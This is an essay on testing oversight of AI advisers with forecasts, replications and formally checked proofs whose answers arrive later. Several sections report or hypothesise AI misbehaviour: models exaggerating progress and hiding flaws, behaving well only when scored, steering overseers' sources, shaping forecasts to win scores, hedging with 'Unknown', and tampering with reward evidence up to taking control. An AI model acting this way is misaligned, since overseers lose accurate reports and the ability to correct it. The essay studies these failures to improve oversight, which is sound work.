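Researchers can also use an early event as a stand-in for the distant outcome. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) suggest using several such indicators together, each closely related to the outcome but only loosely related to the others. Their example uses three early warning signs that experts had named in 2015 for a scenario in which AI disrupts white-collar employment by about 2040.

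The second requirement keeps the indicators from repeating the same information. If $k$ equally good indicators each have a correlation of $r$ with the outcome and $c$ with one another, the correlation of their average with the outcome is

$$\frac{r\sqrt{k}}{\sqrt{1+(k-1)c}}$$

Three indicators with $r=0.4$ have a combined correlation of 0.69 if they are unrelated to one another, but only 0.43 if $c=0.8$, which is hardly better than using one indicator.

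Since the distant outcome hasn't happened, researchers often have no data from which to calculate these correlations. They can ask conditional questions instead: how likely is the outcome if the indicator appears, and how likely is it if the indicator doesn't? Suppose a forecaster gives the indicator a probability $q$, and the outcome a probability $a$ if the indicator appears and $b$ if it doesn't. If these numbers are right, learning whether the indicator appears will improve the expected Brier score on the outcome by

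$$q(1-q)(a-b)^2$$

Here are two possible indicators of an outcome that currently has a 20% chance.

| | Chance of appearing | Outcome if it appears | Outcome if it doesn't | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common indicator | 50% | 30% | 10% | 0.010 |
| Rare indicator | 4% | 80% | 17.5% | 0.015 |

The rare indicator is more informative on average, but 96% of the time it only lowers the forecast from 20% to 17.5%. The common one always changes the forecast by ten percentage points. A researcher who can watch many indicators should include rare ones, while someone who can watch only one or two may prefer common ones, to be sure of learning something.

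These calculations rely on the forecaster's conditional probabilities, which are untested. If a forecaster wrongly believes that an indicator matters a lot, the formula will rank it highly. AI forecasters' conditional probabilities may be especially unreliable. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI forecasters about a year ago, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts he spoke to thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions, and the institute is working on a new measurement.

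An indicator can also help predict an outcome without helping to decide between two forecasters. In the risk tournament, the participants most and least worried about AI largely agreed on 45 shorter-run indicators, although they disagreed about extinction. If both sides give an indicator a 40% chance, we can't use its appearance to decide which side to trust, however much it affects the risk. To settle such a disagreement, researchers should look for an indicator that both sides consider relevant but give different probabilities.

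Using an indicator to choose a policy requires more than correlation. Alexander gives the example of asking whether the economy will be worse if the Democrats win an election. They may win because the economy is already bad, in which case their victory predicts hard times without causing them. An overseer who used even an accurate conditional forecast to decide how to vote would be making a mistake. Adding background conditions to the question, such as the state of the economy before the election, can reduce this problem, but only if the forecaster thinks of the ones that matter.

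The Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations, to test whether AI forecasters can distinguish prediction from causation. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and play it forward many times. They can then measure the decision's actual effect, which is impossible in the real world because history happens only once. It is not yet known whether skill at predicting such effects in a game carries over to real policies.

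Indicators are most dangerous when the adviser can influence them. Suppose a company wants to prevent a rare industrial disaster and judges an AI's safety advice by the number of minor accidents reported in the first year. In the past, factories with fewer reports also had fewer disasters. The AI could recommend better maintenance, which would reduce both reports and disasters, or a complicated reporting form, which would reduce only reports. The correlation in the old data was real, but it is not evidence that the form would prevent disasters. Reports are a safe substitute for disasters as a measure only if the advice affects reports solely by making accidents less common, and fewer minor accidents still mean fewer disasters.

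### Letting a later judgment settle the question

Some questions never have an observable outcome, and others have one that a person must interpret. One of the tournament's questions for 2030 is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. The question will resolve on time, but it measures Bostrom's opinion of whether AGI exists.

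A 2019 experiment used the same principle to make one careful researcher's time go further. She chose ten claims from a history of the Industrial Revolution, such as that Britain's laws were more favourable to industry than those of continental Europe, and spent three minutes on a first estimate for each. Forecasters then predicted what she would conclude after about 45 minutes of research per claim. She picked eight of the ten at random and investigated them over six hours.

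The forecasters had a reason to work on all the claims because they didn't know which ones she would draw. The organisers could in principle have asked about 100 claims and still had her investigate only ten, if they raised the payments to match. Decision markets can similarly multiply the payout on studies that are seldom checked.

The combined prediction of 19 people with an interest in forecasting was much closer to the researcher's conclusions than her own first estimates were. It scored about as well as giving a 70% chance to something that then happens, while her first estimates scored about as badly as giving it a 5% chance. A group of online workers, who had less information about who would judge the claims, did no better than her first estimates. But the organisers estimated that money spent on the forecasters bought only about 73% as much information as the same money spent on the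 researcher. The experiment covered only eight claims from one book, so it shows that such predictions are possible but not how well they would work elsewhere.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, tested whether machine learning could predict people's slower, more careful judgments. More than 800 volunteers gave probabilities that statements were true. Some statements required rough estimates, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg, and others were claims by American politicians and journalists. Each volunteer answered within seconds and could revise the answer over the next few minutes. The researchers then trained programs to predict the slow answers from a mixture of fast and slow ones. Ought's *Predicting Slow Judgments* connects this work to an approach to AI safety in which fast AI systems learn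 to imitate the judgments that people reach with more time and help.

The table shows the average squared difference between the predictions and the probabilities people finally gave, so lower is better.

| Prediction | Estimates | Political claims |
|---|---|---|
| Best program | 0.098 | 0.123 |
| Best program with about 97% of slow answers hidden in training | 0.112 | 0.127 |
| Always 50% | 0.138 | 0.137 |
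| The correct answer, with full confidence | 0.216 | 0.242 |

The programs lost little accuracy when they learned mostly from fast answers, which are much cheaper to collect. But Evans and colleagues warn that the fast and slow answers were too similar for this to be a good test. Extra time improved people's accuracy somewhat, but less than the researchers had hoped.

The last row of the table shows that even a program that gave every correct answer with certainty did worse than one that always predicted 50%. For example, if a statement is true and a person ends up 70% sure of it, predicting 100% gives an error of 0.09, while predicting 50% gives 0.04. A perfect score would require predicting 70%. Having the correct answers did help when the program also had people's usual confidence in true statements and in false ones. With both, it scored 0.111 on estimates and 0.112 on political claims.

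Settling a question by later judgment measures agreement with a considered opinion. That is sensible when the question is about the opinion itself, such as whether a reader will find a paper useful. For questions of fact, it rewards an adviser for matching the judge's mistakes. Suppose a careful researcher reaches the right verdict on 85% of yes-or-no claims. An adviser who always knows the truth will agree with 85% of the verdicts. Another adviser who can predict the researcher perfectly will agree with all of them and be wrong on 15% of the claims. The second adviser scores higher by repeating the researcher's mistakes on the claims where the first could have corrected the researcher.

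More time may help, but it can't supply evidence that nobody has found or understanding that the researcher lacks. In the 2019 experiment, the researcher spent three more hours on each of two claims and reconsidered the others a week later. Her conclusions were very consistent, which makes it less likely that they were hasty or arbitrary. But a person can be consistently wrong, especially if they use the same sources and methods the second time.

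The forecasters could also influence the verdict. Before the researcher reached her conclusions, she read a list of the facts and sources they had found, with their opinions removed. This saved her some time, but an AI adviser could choose sources that led her towards the answer it had predicted, which would improve its score even if that answer was false. An oversight test could prevent this by giving the researcher independently chosen sources, or check for it by comparing the verdicts of two researchers, only one of whom has seen the adviser's list.

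Researchers can estimate how often considered opinions are wrong by including some claims that a later event will settle among those being judged. The political claims in the study by Evans and colleagues wouldn't work, because their answer key was the verdicts of professional fact-checkers, which are also considered opinions. If a researcher judged 100 claims about unpublished measurements and got 85 right, the estimated error rate would be 15%, give or take about seven percentage points. That rate might not apply to questions that never resolve, but it would at least show how far to trust the researcher's verdicts on questions that do.

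## Unsolved questions whose answers can be checked later

Once somebody proposes an answer to an unsolved problem in mathematics or programming, other people or a computer can often check it, whereas even a careful researcher may never be able to confirm why Britain industrialised first. An adviser who solves an unsolved problem in either field has done something no expert had managed. Luck plays little part, because a proof is either right or wrong. The agent score difference, which measures how much an adviser gains by arguing for the truth, therefore doesn't shrink as it does on uncertain events.

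### Five hundred unanswered questions

Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected 500 unsolved questions for *UQ* from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. They started with about 3 million unanswered questions from 80 sites, on subjects from mathematics to mythology, and filtered them in three stages.

1. Simple rules kept questions that were at least two years old, had many views and votes, and had no answers at all. This left 33,916.
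2. One language model tried to answer each question. Another then judged whether the question was clear, solvable and objective, and whether the attempt was likely to be right. Removing unclear and easy questions left 7,685.
3. Human reviewers chose the final 500.

Some of these questions may be unsolved only because nobody with the right knowledge has read them. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that an AI with good web search might answer those quickly.

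### Screening answers without an answer key

Experts didn't have time to read every model's answer to every question. The researchers therefore built validators, which are combinations of checks by language models, to remove wrong answers first. A validator is an overseer that may be no more capable than the model it checks. The main one works in three steps:

1. A model reads the proposed answer, guesses what question it answers, and compares this guess with the real question.
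2. The model looks for errors of fact, arithmetic and logic.
3. The model judges whether the answer is correct and complete.

The model gives three verdicts at each step, and a single rejection eliminates the answer.

The researchers had no answers to the 500 unsolved questions, so they could not tell which approvals were mistakes. To find the best combination of checks, they tuned the validators on 500 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of extremely hard questions with known answers. Five models answered these questions, and about 13% of their answers were right. The numbers of approvals in the table are calculated from the published percentages, and the last row is an added comparison.

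| Validator | Answers approved | Approved answers that were right | Right answers approved | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one simple question | 445 | 13% | 91% | 22% |
| o3, one simple question | 246 | 21% | 78% | 58% |
| o3, three steps | 71 | 31% | 34% | 82% |
| o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three steps each | 40 | 40% | 25% | 85% |
| Reject everything | 0 | – | 0% | 87% |

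Strict validators gave more correct verdicts than lenient ones mainly because most answers were wrong. Rejecting every answer would have given more correct verdicts than any validator did. The share of approved answers that were right is a more useful measure for someone who has to act on them. Even with the best validator, 24 of the 40 approved answers were wrong.

Simple validators also tended to overrate models from their own company. The three-step check with o3 seemed to remove this bias, but Nie and colleagues measured bias as the share of answers a validator approved minus the share that were right. The three-step check approved 14% of the answers, and 13% of all the answers were right, so its measured bias was close to zero even though more than two-thirds of the answers it approved were wrong.

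The researchers then ran a three-step validator on eight models' answers to the 500 unsolved questions. It approved at least one answer for 144 questions. By 22 September 2025, people had checked answers to 91 of these 144 and confirmed answers to only 10, six of them in mathematics. Many of the wrong answers cited works that don't exist. All eight models are now more than a year old, so these results are a poor guide to how many of the questions AI can answer today.

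The true success rate could be higher than 10 in 91, because it is easier to show that an answer is wrong than that it is right, and the other 53 questions may include more correct answers. The validator found a right answer to between 7% of the 144 questions, if none of those 53 has a correct answer, and 44%, if all of them do.

Even a rate near 11% would not mean that the validator had become less discerning. Suppose a share $\pi$ of all answers is right, and a validator approves a share $r$ of the right answers and $f$ of the wrong ones. The share of approved answers that are right is then

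$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r+(1-\pi)f}$$

For the three-step check with o3, $r$ was about 0.34 and $f$ about 0.113. With 13% of answers right, as on the exam, the formula gives 31%. If only 4% of the answers to unsolved questions were right, it would give 11%. An overseer with equally good judgment will therefore approve more wrong answers as the problems get harder and right answers become rarer.

### Proofs that a computer can check

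UQ still depends on people to settle each question. In mathematics, a computer can do this instead if somebody translates the proof into a language such as Lean. A program then rejects the proof unless every step follows from definitions and earlier steps by fixed rules.

In 2026, AI systems began to settle long-open problems with proofs in this form. Aaronson's *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance* describes how Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus solved nine problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and wrote the Lean proofs itself. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture.

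The Unique Games Conjecture concerns puzzles with many variables and many rules, each linking two variables. For each value of one variable, the rule allows exactly one value of the other. It is easy to tell whether any solution satisfies every rule. The conjecture is that, when the variables can take enough different values, it is extremely hard to tell a puzzle in which some solution satisfies 99% of the rules from one in which no solution satisfies more than 1%. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) calls it an iconic question in the study of how hard problems are to solve.

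The proof came with a Lean certificate, but Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* the next day that apparently no human had yet understood it, or almost any of the others. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who is married to Aaronson and had worked towards a proof for years, found the paper impossible to read without AI help. She complained of irrelevant citations and of earlier work mentioned without any explanation of why it could be used. She asked OpenAI's Astra model to combine claims from all over the paper into a clear statement of what one component did.

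The proof was correct but had many of the signs by which experts normally recognise a bad one. A reader who judged it by its writing would probably have underestimated the chance that it was right. But Moshkovitz didn't state a probability, and the certificate was already public, so we can't infer from her reaction how well experts judge such proofs.

### Rating a proof before the formal check

An oversight test could use the time between a readable proof and its Lean version. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's account of ten earlier results, for which the formal version came after the manuscript. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% of the 372 problems in the October release had a complete Lean certificate by 10 October, which leaves about 216 without one. In *Sharing AI progress in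 mathematics*, OpenAI promises further formal versions as it obtains them.

A test on such proofs could follow the same four steps as other questions with delayed answers. Researchers would write the theorem in Lean, and specialists would confirm that the Lean statement matches the intended theorem. An overseer, such as a graduate student or a weaker model, would rate the manuscript before and after hearing an AI adviser defend or attack it. Days or weeks later, once Lean had accepted a formal version of the proof or somebody had found a fatal error, the researchers could score both ratings.

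In October, this test would have had too few wrong proofs. About 156 problems had certificates. *Mathslopapocalypse* (Grossman, 2026), citing Retraction Watch, reports that OpenAI had withdrawn only three papers and revised 14 within a day of the release. An overseer who approved everything would have been right on about 98% of the settled cases. The researchers couldn't have counted the remaining proofs as wrong, because a missing certificate may only mean that nobody has finished writing one.

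Asking about lemmas, the intermediate claims from which mathematicians build a long proof, could provide a more balanced set of questions. A model's failed proof attempts probably contain plausible but false lemmas, and Lean can check disproofs as well as proofs. Overseers would then rate a mixture of true and false lemmas without knowing which attempt each came from. Lemmas from the same attempt are related, though, so 20 of them would provide less evidence than 20 from different attempts.

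Nobody appears to have published results on how well experts or weaker models judged the 2026 proofs before the formal check. Experts have graded other AI proofs, though. The Washington Post reported in June 2026 on the second round of First Proof, a test of AI organised by mathematicians. Thirty mathematicians graded answers from four AI systems, and seven of the ten problems received at least one passing answer. If somebody later formalised those answers, the grades could be scored the same way as the overseers' probabilities.

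In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) propose a method for evaluating answers that people can't check as a whole. AI critics look for a specific fault, such as a counterexample to a lemma, and judges decide only whether that complaint is valid. The answer counts as correct if no complaint succeeds. A panel of models judges first, and people decide when its members disagree. In a trial on mathematics with eight models, the rankings stayed consistent when weaker models replaced the human judges.

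Consistent rankings don't show how many of the accepted answers were wrong, and Marro and colleagues acknowledge that an answer can survive criticism without being correct. Checking answers in Lean could show how often this happens. It could also show how often the method rejects correct answers, which may happen when critics complain that an answer is too obscure to check. The Unique Games paper might have failed for that reason.

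### What a formal check leaves open

Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but a person has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original one. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, says that no positive whole numbers satisfy $x^n+y^n=z^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. If somebody left out "positive" when writing the theorem in Lean, Lean would accept $0^3+1^3=1^3$ as a counterexample. An overseer who had correctly judged the original theorem would then get a bad score.

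Four days after the October release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that its formal statements matched the original problems. Confirming this is usually much less work than checking the proofs. One of the proofs shows that the Riemann zeta function, which describes how prime numbers are distributed, has no zeros in part of the region where mathematicians had been unable to rule them out. The formal statement of this result takes nine lines and uses a standard definition of the function. Formal proofs can be far longer. Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis in November, and the Lean code ran to 17.4 million lines, according to *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026).

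Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that Erdős stated some of his problems ambiguously, so mathematicians had to decide what he meant, and that some problems listed as open had been solved years earlier. In an oversight test, an adviser might have found the old solution rather than solving the problem, and an overseer with web access might find it too.

A formal proof of the theorem also doesn't establish that the manuscript was right. Whoever translates the proof into Lean may find a gap and fill it with a new argument. An overseer who noticed the gap and gave the manuscript a low probability of being correct would deserve credit, but would lose points if the researchers scored only whether the theorem was proved. The researchers should record every repair, and decide in advance which kinds of gap count as fatal errors.

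Most subjects have no proof checker like Lean. UQ includes questions about history and science fiction, and no program can derive their answers from definitions. Predictions about experiments, including those in AI research, must be checked by measurement. Tests based on formal proofs can therefore show how well people judge mathematical arguments, but people may be better or worse at judging other kinds of work.

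### Which problems get solved

The solved problems are also not a random sample of those that AI systems attempt. After OpenAI announced the ten earlier results, its researcher Noam Brown said the company had tried other major problems without success. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI hadn't disclosed how many. In October the company gave a figure, which Leech and colleagues put at 372 results from about 4,000 problems.

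An overseer's record on published proofs could therefore be misleading. Suppose an overseer approves 90% of right proofs and 30% of wrong ones. If 369 of 372 published proofs are right, more than 99% of the overseer's approvals will be correct. But if the model also wrote a convincing but wrong proof for each of the other 3,628 problems, and the overseer judged all 4,000 proofs, only about 23% of the approvals would be correct. The model may well have admitted failure on many of those problems, so the true figure could be much higher, but nobody can calculate it without the unpublished attempts.

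When problems are chosen in advance, the ones AI fails to solve can be counted too. A commenter on the newsletter Understanding AI pointed out in August that AI had solved three of the 50 problems in FrontierMath's collection of open problems, mostly less interesting ones. Language models ranked the problems in a larger list, ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), by importance, and OpenAI's October release included results on 90 of them. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved in the previous six months.

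Counterexamples are unusually easy to check, but they made up only 21% of OpenAI's October results, and djbinder found that they made up about a fifth of AI results on the 300 most-mentioned problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

Good problems may also run out. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) compares this to a shortage of drinking water in a country surrounded by ocean. Anyone can invent endless open problems, such as finding a very distant digit of pi, but few would teach mathematicians anything. An oversight test can still use some of the dull ones, since it only needs arguments that are hard for the overseer to judge but that Lean can check. However, mathematicians have never studied these problems closely, so overseers practising on them would have little earlier work to compare an argument against.

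## How closely these tests resemble supervising superhuman judgment

Forecasts, replications and open mathematical problems make useful tests because their answers eventually become known, but oversight matters most for questions whose answers may never be known, such as whether an AI's safety research is sound. There are serious arguments both for and against expecting an overseer who does well on forecasts to be good at judging safety research.

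### The case for resemblance

*Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk about measuring progress in oversight, lists three properties that a test task should have. The task should come from the real world, be too hard for people to evaluate without help, and have some way to check whether they got it right. A delayed-resolution question has all three properties, though the answer becomes known only after the overseer's judgment.

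Researchers also can't tune an oversight method to answers that nobody has yet, whereas in sandwiching they can tune it to answers that are already known. This protection weakens after the first batch of questions resolves, because researchers who revise the method start to learn what works on that kind of question. For example, they may learn that cautious overseers do well when most of the events don't happen.

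In these tests, the AI can also be more capable than the best human expert. This advantage is still mostly theoretical for world events, where AI systems have only about matched the best human forecasters, but in mathematics they have already solved problems that no expert had managed to solve.

Scientists have repeatedly discovered things that nobody knew, with nobody more capable to check their work, partly because some theories correctly predicted experiments and some inventions worked. People who supervise a superhuman AI face a similar task, so they might also rely on outcomes. But mathematics and philosophy have progressed without experiments. Science also corrects its mistakes much better in physics, where hypotheses are easy to test, than in psychology, as Bowkis and colleagues point out. Research on whether an AI is safe may be more like psychology.

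### Outcomes can replace the overseer

Once the outcomes of these questions are known, developers can train a model directly on them, as Han et al. and Turtel et al. do, without an overseer to rate the answers. Testing oversight on such questions may therefore seem pointless.

*Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (Ought, 2022) describes how developers can oversee a system by checking the steps of its reasoning instead of rewarding it for its final results. For example, a developer supervising outcomes would train a business adviser on the returns its decisions earned, while one supervising process would train it to imitate decisions that a person, with AI help, judged in advance to be good. Engineers relied on process when they expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work, because they had no record of similar launches but understood its parts and the plan for deploying it.

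Ought prefers supervising process to supervising outcomes, partly because outcomes are hard or impossible to collect for long-range forecasts, AI policy and safety research. Developers who train only on outcomes may therefore get an AI that predicts the next 30 minutes well but the next 30 years poorly. A capable system may also find it easier to corrupt the measurement of outcomes than to do the job well. Ought concedes that in computer vision and language processing, systems trained on final results have replaced more structured ones. A commenter on Ought's essay thought people's limited supervision time might be better spent specifying the right outcomes.

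Some evidence suggests that models behave worse on work that is hard to check. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 post from the AI safety group Redwood Research, describes one researcher's experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The models exaggerated what they had achieved and skipped difficult parts of a task without saying so, mostly on large or unusual tasks that no program could easily grade. One model built a set of reasoning questions that accidentally gave away an intermediate answer. It presented a neat sample without comment when the researcher asked to see some of the data, but named the flaw immediately when asked whether there were any issues.

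Newer models have since replaced both of these. The post gave a 70% chance that such behaviour would be much rarer on comparable tasks within a year, but predicted that the problem would last on tasks where experts disagree and where checking the work is almost as hard as doing it.

The objection shows that developers don't need overseers when they train on questions that resolve. These questions can still be good tests, because experimenters can withhold the outcome from the oversight method and use it only to score the overseer.

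Process supervision also needs this kind of check. Ought sketches a procedure for deciding whether to take iron supplements, in which a person clarifies the question, searches for studies, discards the weak or irrelevant ones and summarises the rest. The conclusion could be wrong even if every step looked sensible. Researchers could find out how often this happens by applying the procedure to questions that large unpublished trials are about to settle.

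*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, similarly recommends that developers keep independent checks out of training when models learn from their own confidence or from a vote among their own answers. Neither signal can detect a mistake that all the answers share. Outcomes could be one of the independent checks.

Carlsmith suggests in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that AI systems could do a great deal of research that people can check by experiment or formal proof, and that the results might help people automate the conceptual research that they can't check either way. On this view, questions that resolve are useful even if the most important ones never resolve.

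### Chance limits an adviser's lead

An AI adviser could predict world events better than people do, but it couldn't be superhuman in the way that a chess program is, because nobody can predict everything. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (Pilditch, 2024) describes two obstacles that computing power doesn't remove: the number of ways in which facts can interact grows explosively, and some uncertainties can't be resolved at all. These obstacles limit even the best possible forecaster. In January 2024, Pilditch found no evidence that any AI was better than people. Since then, AI systems have finished first and second in the Metaculus Cup.

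Forecasting may leave little room to outperform the best people, though Chandak and colleagues note that nobody knows where the limit of predictability lies. In October 2025, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081 on ForecastBench, where lower is better. If the best achievable score on those questions were 0.06, no honest forecaster could beat them by more than 0.021 in the long run. Learning to oversee an adviser with such a small lead would give an overseer little practice for one whose work is far beyond their own abilities.

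Chance matters much less in questions about the shape of a protein or the truth of a theorem than in forecasts, so these questions are better for imitating a wide gap in ability between an AI and its overseer.

Highly uncertain forecasts resemble one important part of safety work. The plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine ends with an estimate of the probability that the next AI system is not secretly pursuing its own goals. To make that estimate, people have to combine many studies whose errors may be linked. Suppose each of ten studies has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous system. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on an assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and all of them miss the system if it is false, that chance is at least 5%.

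For this reason, Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing AI agents' predictions on sets of correlated events. Questions that all depend on one election would suit this test, although they are a problem when researchers want a large independent sample.

### A probability is not a plan

A superhuman AI would often give its overseer a plan, a design or a long argument. These are much harder to score than a probability. Chandak and colleagues left long written forecasts out of their study because it is unclear how to grade them.

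Their results also show that a good score doesn't guarantee useful advice. They trained a model to name an outcome and give a confidence level. When they rewarded it only with a version of the Brier score, it answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time, which was a safe way to avoid losing points. Adding a reward for correct answers reduced the share to about 4%. On yes-or-no questions, bad reasoning also often leads to the right answer by luck, so an overseer can accept the right forecast without having understood the argument for it.

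One reply is that plans contain predictions. A plan to test a new model for dishonesty might assume that the model won't recognise the test and that repeating the test will give similar results. Researchers could pick out such claims and score the ones that resolve. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* describes a comparable approach to training, in which a program checks the parts of a problem that have definite answers and a trained evaluator grades the rest.

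Good scores on the separate claims could still overstate an overseer's reliability. If a plan depends on five claims and the overseer judges each correctly 90% of the time, they will judge all five correctly only 59% of the time, assuming independent errors. They also have to decide whether the plan would work if all five claims were true. And when an overseer rejects a plan, nobody learns what it would have achieved unless researchers carry it out anyway, which is feasible for a small computing experiment but hardly for a national policy.

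Value judgments are a harder problem because tests with delayed answers cover only the factual beliefs they depend on. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* discusses an AI that lobbies a government to reduce the risks from AI. People would have to decide how persuasive to let it be, and whether that should change if a rival AI is using extreme persuasion. Later events could show what the lobbying achieved, but not whether it was acceptable.

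### Overseers can copy a market price

When a question has a public market price, an overseer can score well by copying it and ignoring the adviser. No such price will exist for a claim that only a superhuman AI understands.

AI advisers may depend on market prices as well. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) tested AI agents on 287 questions in nine fields, including finance, health and sport. Without search, every model did worse than the market consensus. Access to search raised the models' scores by an average of 3.4 points on an index based on the Brier score and brought the leading agents level with the market. The agents may have found the prices or articles that mentioned them, but ordinary news would also have helped, and the comparison can't separate the two effects.

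Researchers can design around this objection more easily than the others. They can use unpublished measurements, or questions that AI agents write from the news and nobody trades on. They can also show everybody the market price and give credit only for improvements on it.

Copying a market price also lets an overseer use other people's knowledge without evaluating it, so a market could itself be an oversight method. This is less reassuring if AI systems do most of the trading, because the overseer is then deferring to AI.

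### Models may behave well only when they expect a score

A forecasting question usually comes with a date and a rule for resolving it, so an AI can easily tell that somebody will check its answer. It might give honest advice on such questions and careless or dishonest advice on others. According to *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, developers need models that behave well for the right reasons, because only then can people expect good behaviour in situations they can't check. The essay adds that, when it was written, people could still understand what models were doing by reviewing their work directly. That is no longer always true in mathematics, since apparently almost nobody had understood OpenAI's October proofs when the company released them.

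Redwood Research considers two ways an AI might come to do well only on tests. First, it may reason explicitly about what people are likely to test. Researchers could look for this by misleading the AI about the tests, if necessary by building a fake world around it, and seeing whether its behaviour changes. Second, training may have given the AI habits that happen to please its graders. Researchers could detect these habits by deliberately using worse graders in training and measuring how much worse the AI becomes on tasks they can still check properly.

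Forecasts allow a simpler experiment, proposed here rather than in Redwood's post. Researchers would randomly label each question "scored" or "unscored", show the adviser the labels, and then score every question. Suppose the adviser's average Brier score is 0.15 on the questions it expects to be scored and 0.19 on the others. With enough questions to rule out luck, the 0.04 difference would show how much expecting a score improves its forecasts. The same experiment would work on overseers, who may also take less care when they think nobody will check.

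If the two scores were the same, the adviser might not have believed the labels. Researchers can also only disguise whether a question will be checked if it plausibly might or might not be. They could hide which of 3,000 published studies they will replicate, as SCORE did, but an AI will know that no event next Friday can settle whether a research programme makes sense.

### Forecasts can change what they predict

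Scoring rules such as the Brier score reward honesty only if the forecast doesn't affect the event. Turtel and colleagues describe the outcomes they train on as independent of the model. That is true of past events, but a live forecast from an AI that many people trust might change the outcome.

Suppose a bank has a 20% chance of failing this month if a trusted AI forecasts 0%. Each extra percentage point in the forecast frightens some customers into withdrawing their money and adds half a point to the chance of failure. If the forecast is $f$, the chance of failure is $p=0.2+0.5f$, and the expected Brier score is

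$$(f-p)^2+p(1-p)=0.2+0.1f$$

| Forecast | Actual chance of failure | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.20 |
| 40% | 40% | 0.24 |
| 100% | 70% | 0.30 |

The only accurate forecast is 40%, but the AI gets a better score by saying 0%. In this case the false forecast also makes the bank safer. If the chance of failure started at 40% instead of 20%, the accurate forecast would be 80%, but the AI would score best by saying 100%, which would raise the chance of failure to 90%. The AI improves its score by making the event more predictable, whether that helps or harms the bank.

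An AI could also interfere with the evidence. Redwood Research warns that models might learn to tamper in lasting ways with the results that people will later use to decide the models' rewards, and that this could eventually lead an AI to take control from people.

Researchers can keep forecasts from affecting the outcomes by sealing them until the questions resolve, or by asking about events that nobody involved can influence. These precautions make the scores trustworthy but make the test less like real supervision, because overseers usually want advice so that they can act on it.

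In a more realistic test, the adviser would predict the result of each option, and the overseer would choose which one to carry out. As in a decision market, the researchers would sometimes carry out a different option, chosen at random, so that the adviser couldn't keep a prediction from being checked by talking the overseer out of that option. Small machine-learning experiments like those of Bansal and colleagues would be cheap enough for this.

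### From questions that resolve to questions that don't

The main disagreement is over whether an oversight method that works on questions that resolve also works on questions that don't. Nobody can measure this directly. Bowkis and colleagues imagine training an AI to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it will learn to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. People couldn't tell whether the skill had transferred unless they could judge the new experiment.

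Training is one reason to expect overseers to miss more mistakes on questions that don't resolve. Developers can use outcomes, when they have them, to correct an adviser's mistakes. Without outcomes, developers who train on human judgment can reward only the answers that overseers approve of, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be ones that overseers don't notice. Suppose each wrong argument has an independent 10% chance of getting past an overseer. If an adviser can try 20 wrong arguments and use the most convincing, there is an 88% chance that at least one of them would get past.

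An adviser trained on outcomes would make the overseer's job look too easy. To imitate a question that never resolves, researchers would have to train the adviser only on overseers' approval and use outcomes only to score the final test.

Redwood's informal observations of Claude suggest that such a problem already exists. The researcher had other copies of the AI review its work, and their reviews were reasonably accurate in straightforward cases. On harder tasks, their ratings could be surprisingly unrelated to real progress, partly because the attempts that cheated achieved less but looked better. Reviewers did better when they knew what kind of cheating to look for.

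Researchers can get indirect evidence by choosing a method on quick questions and testing it on slow ones, as suggested earlier for next-day questions. Suppose they try five oversight methods on questions that resolve within a week, and the best improves overseers' Brier scores by 0.03. When they test that method on new questions, it improves scores by 0.02 on one-week questions and 0.01 on one-year questions. The drop from 0.03 to 0.02 probably reflects the luck that helped the method come first, so the fair comparison is between 0.02 and 0.01. By that comparison, about half of the improvement carried over to the longer horizon.

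The difficulty of checking an AI's work may be a more important difference than the longer horizon. Redwood Research points out that developers could test an AI on a project a fifth as long as the ones they want to entrust to it, so its good behaviour would only have to last five times longer than in the test. But checking such a project could take people many months or even years.

Redwood therefore suggests varying the quality of oversight as well. Researchers would choose a method using cheap, weak checks, then evaluate it with expensive, better ones to see how much worse it looks than they expected. They could also train on one kind of task and test on a very different kind. An oversight method chosen on forecasts, for example, should also work on replications and mathematical proofs. If it doesn't, there is little reason to trust it on questions nobody can score. Success would be encouraging,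 but the method might still depend on all these tasks having clear answers.

Forecasting could also test whether an AI makes an effort on unfamiliar work. Redwood proposes keeping forecasting out of an AI's training, then giving it a huge amount of resources and asking it to forecast. A well-aligned AI might train a copy of itself to forecast and then sensibly combine the copy's answers with other evidence. Developers can run this test only while they leave forecasting out of training, and several groups have already shown that training on forecasts works.

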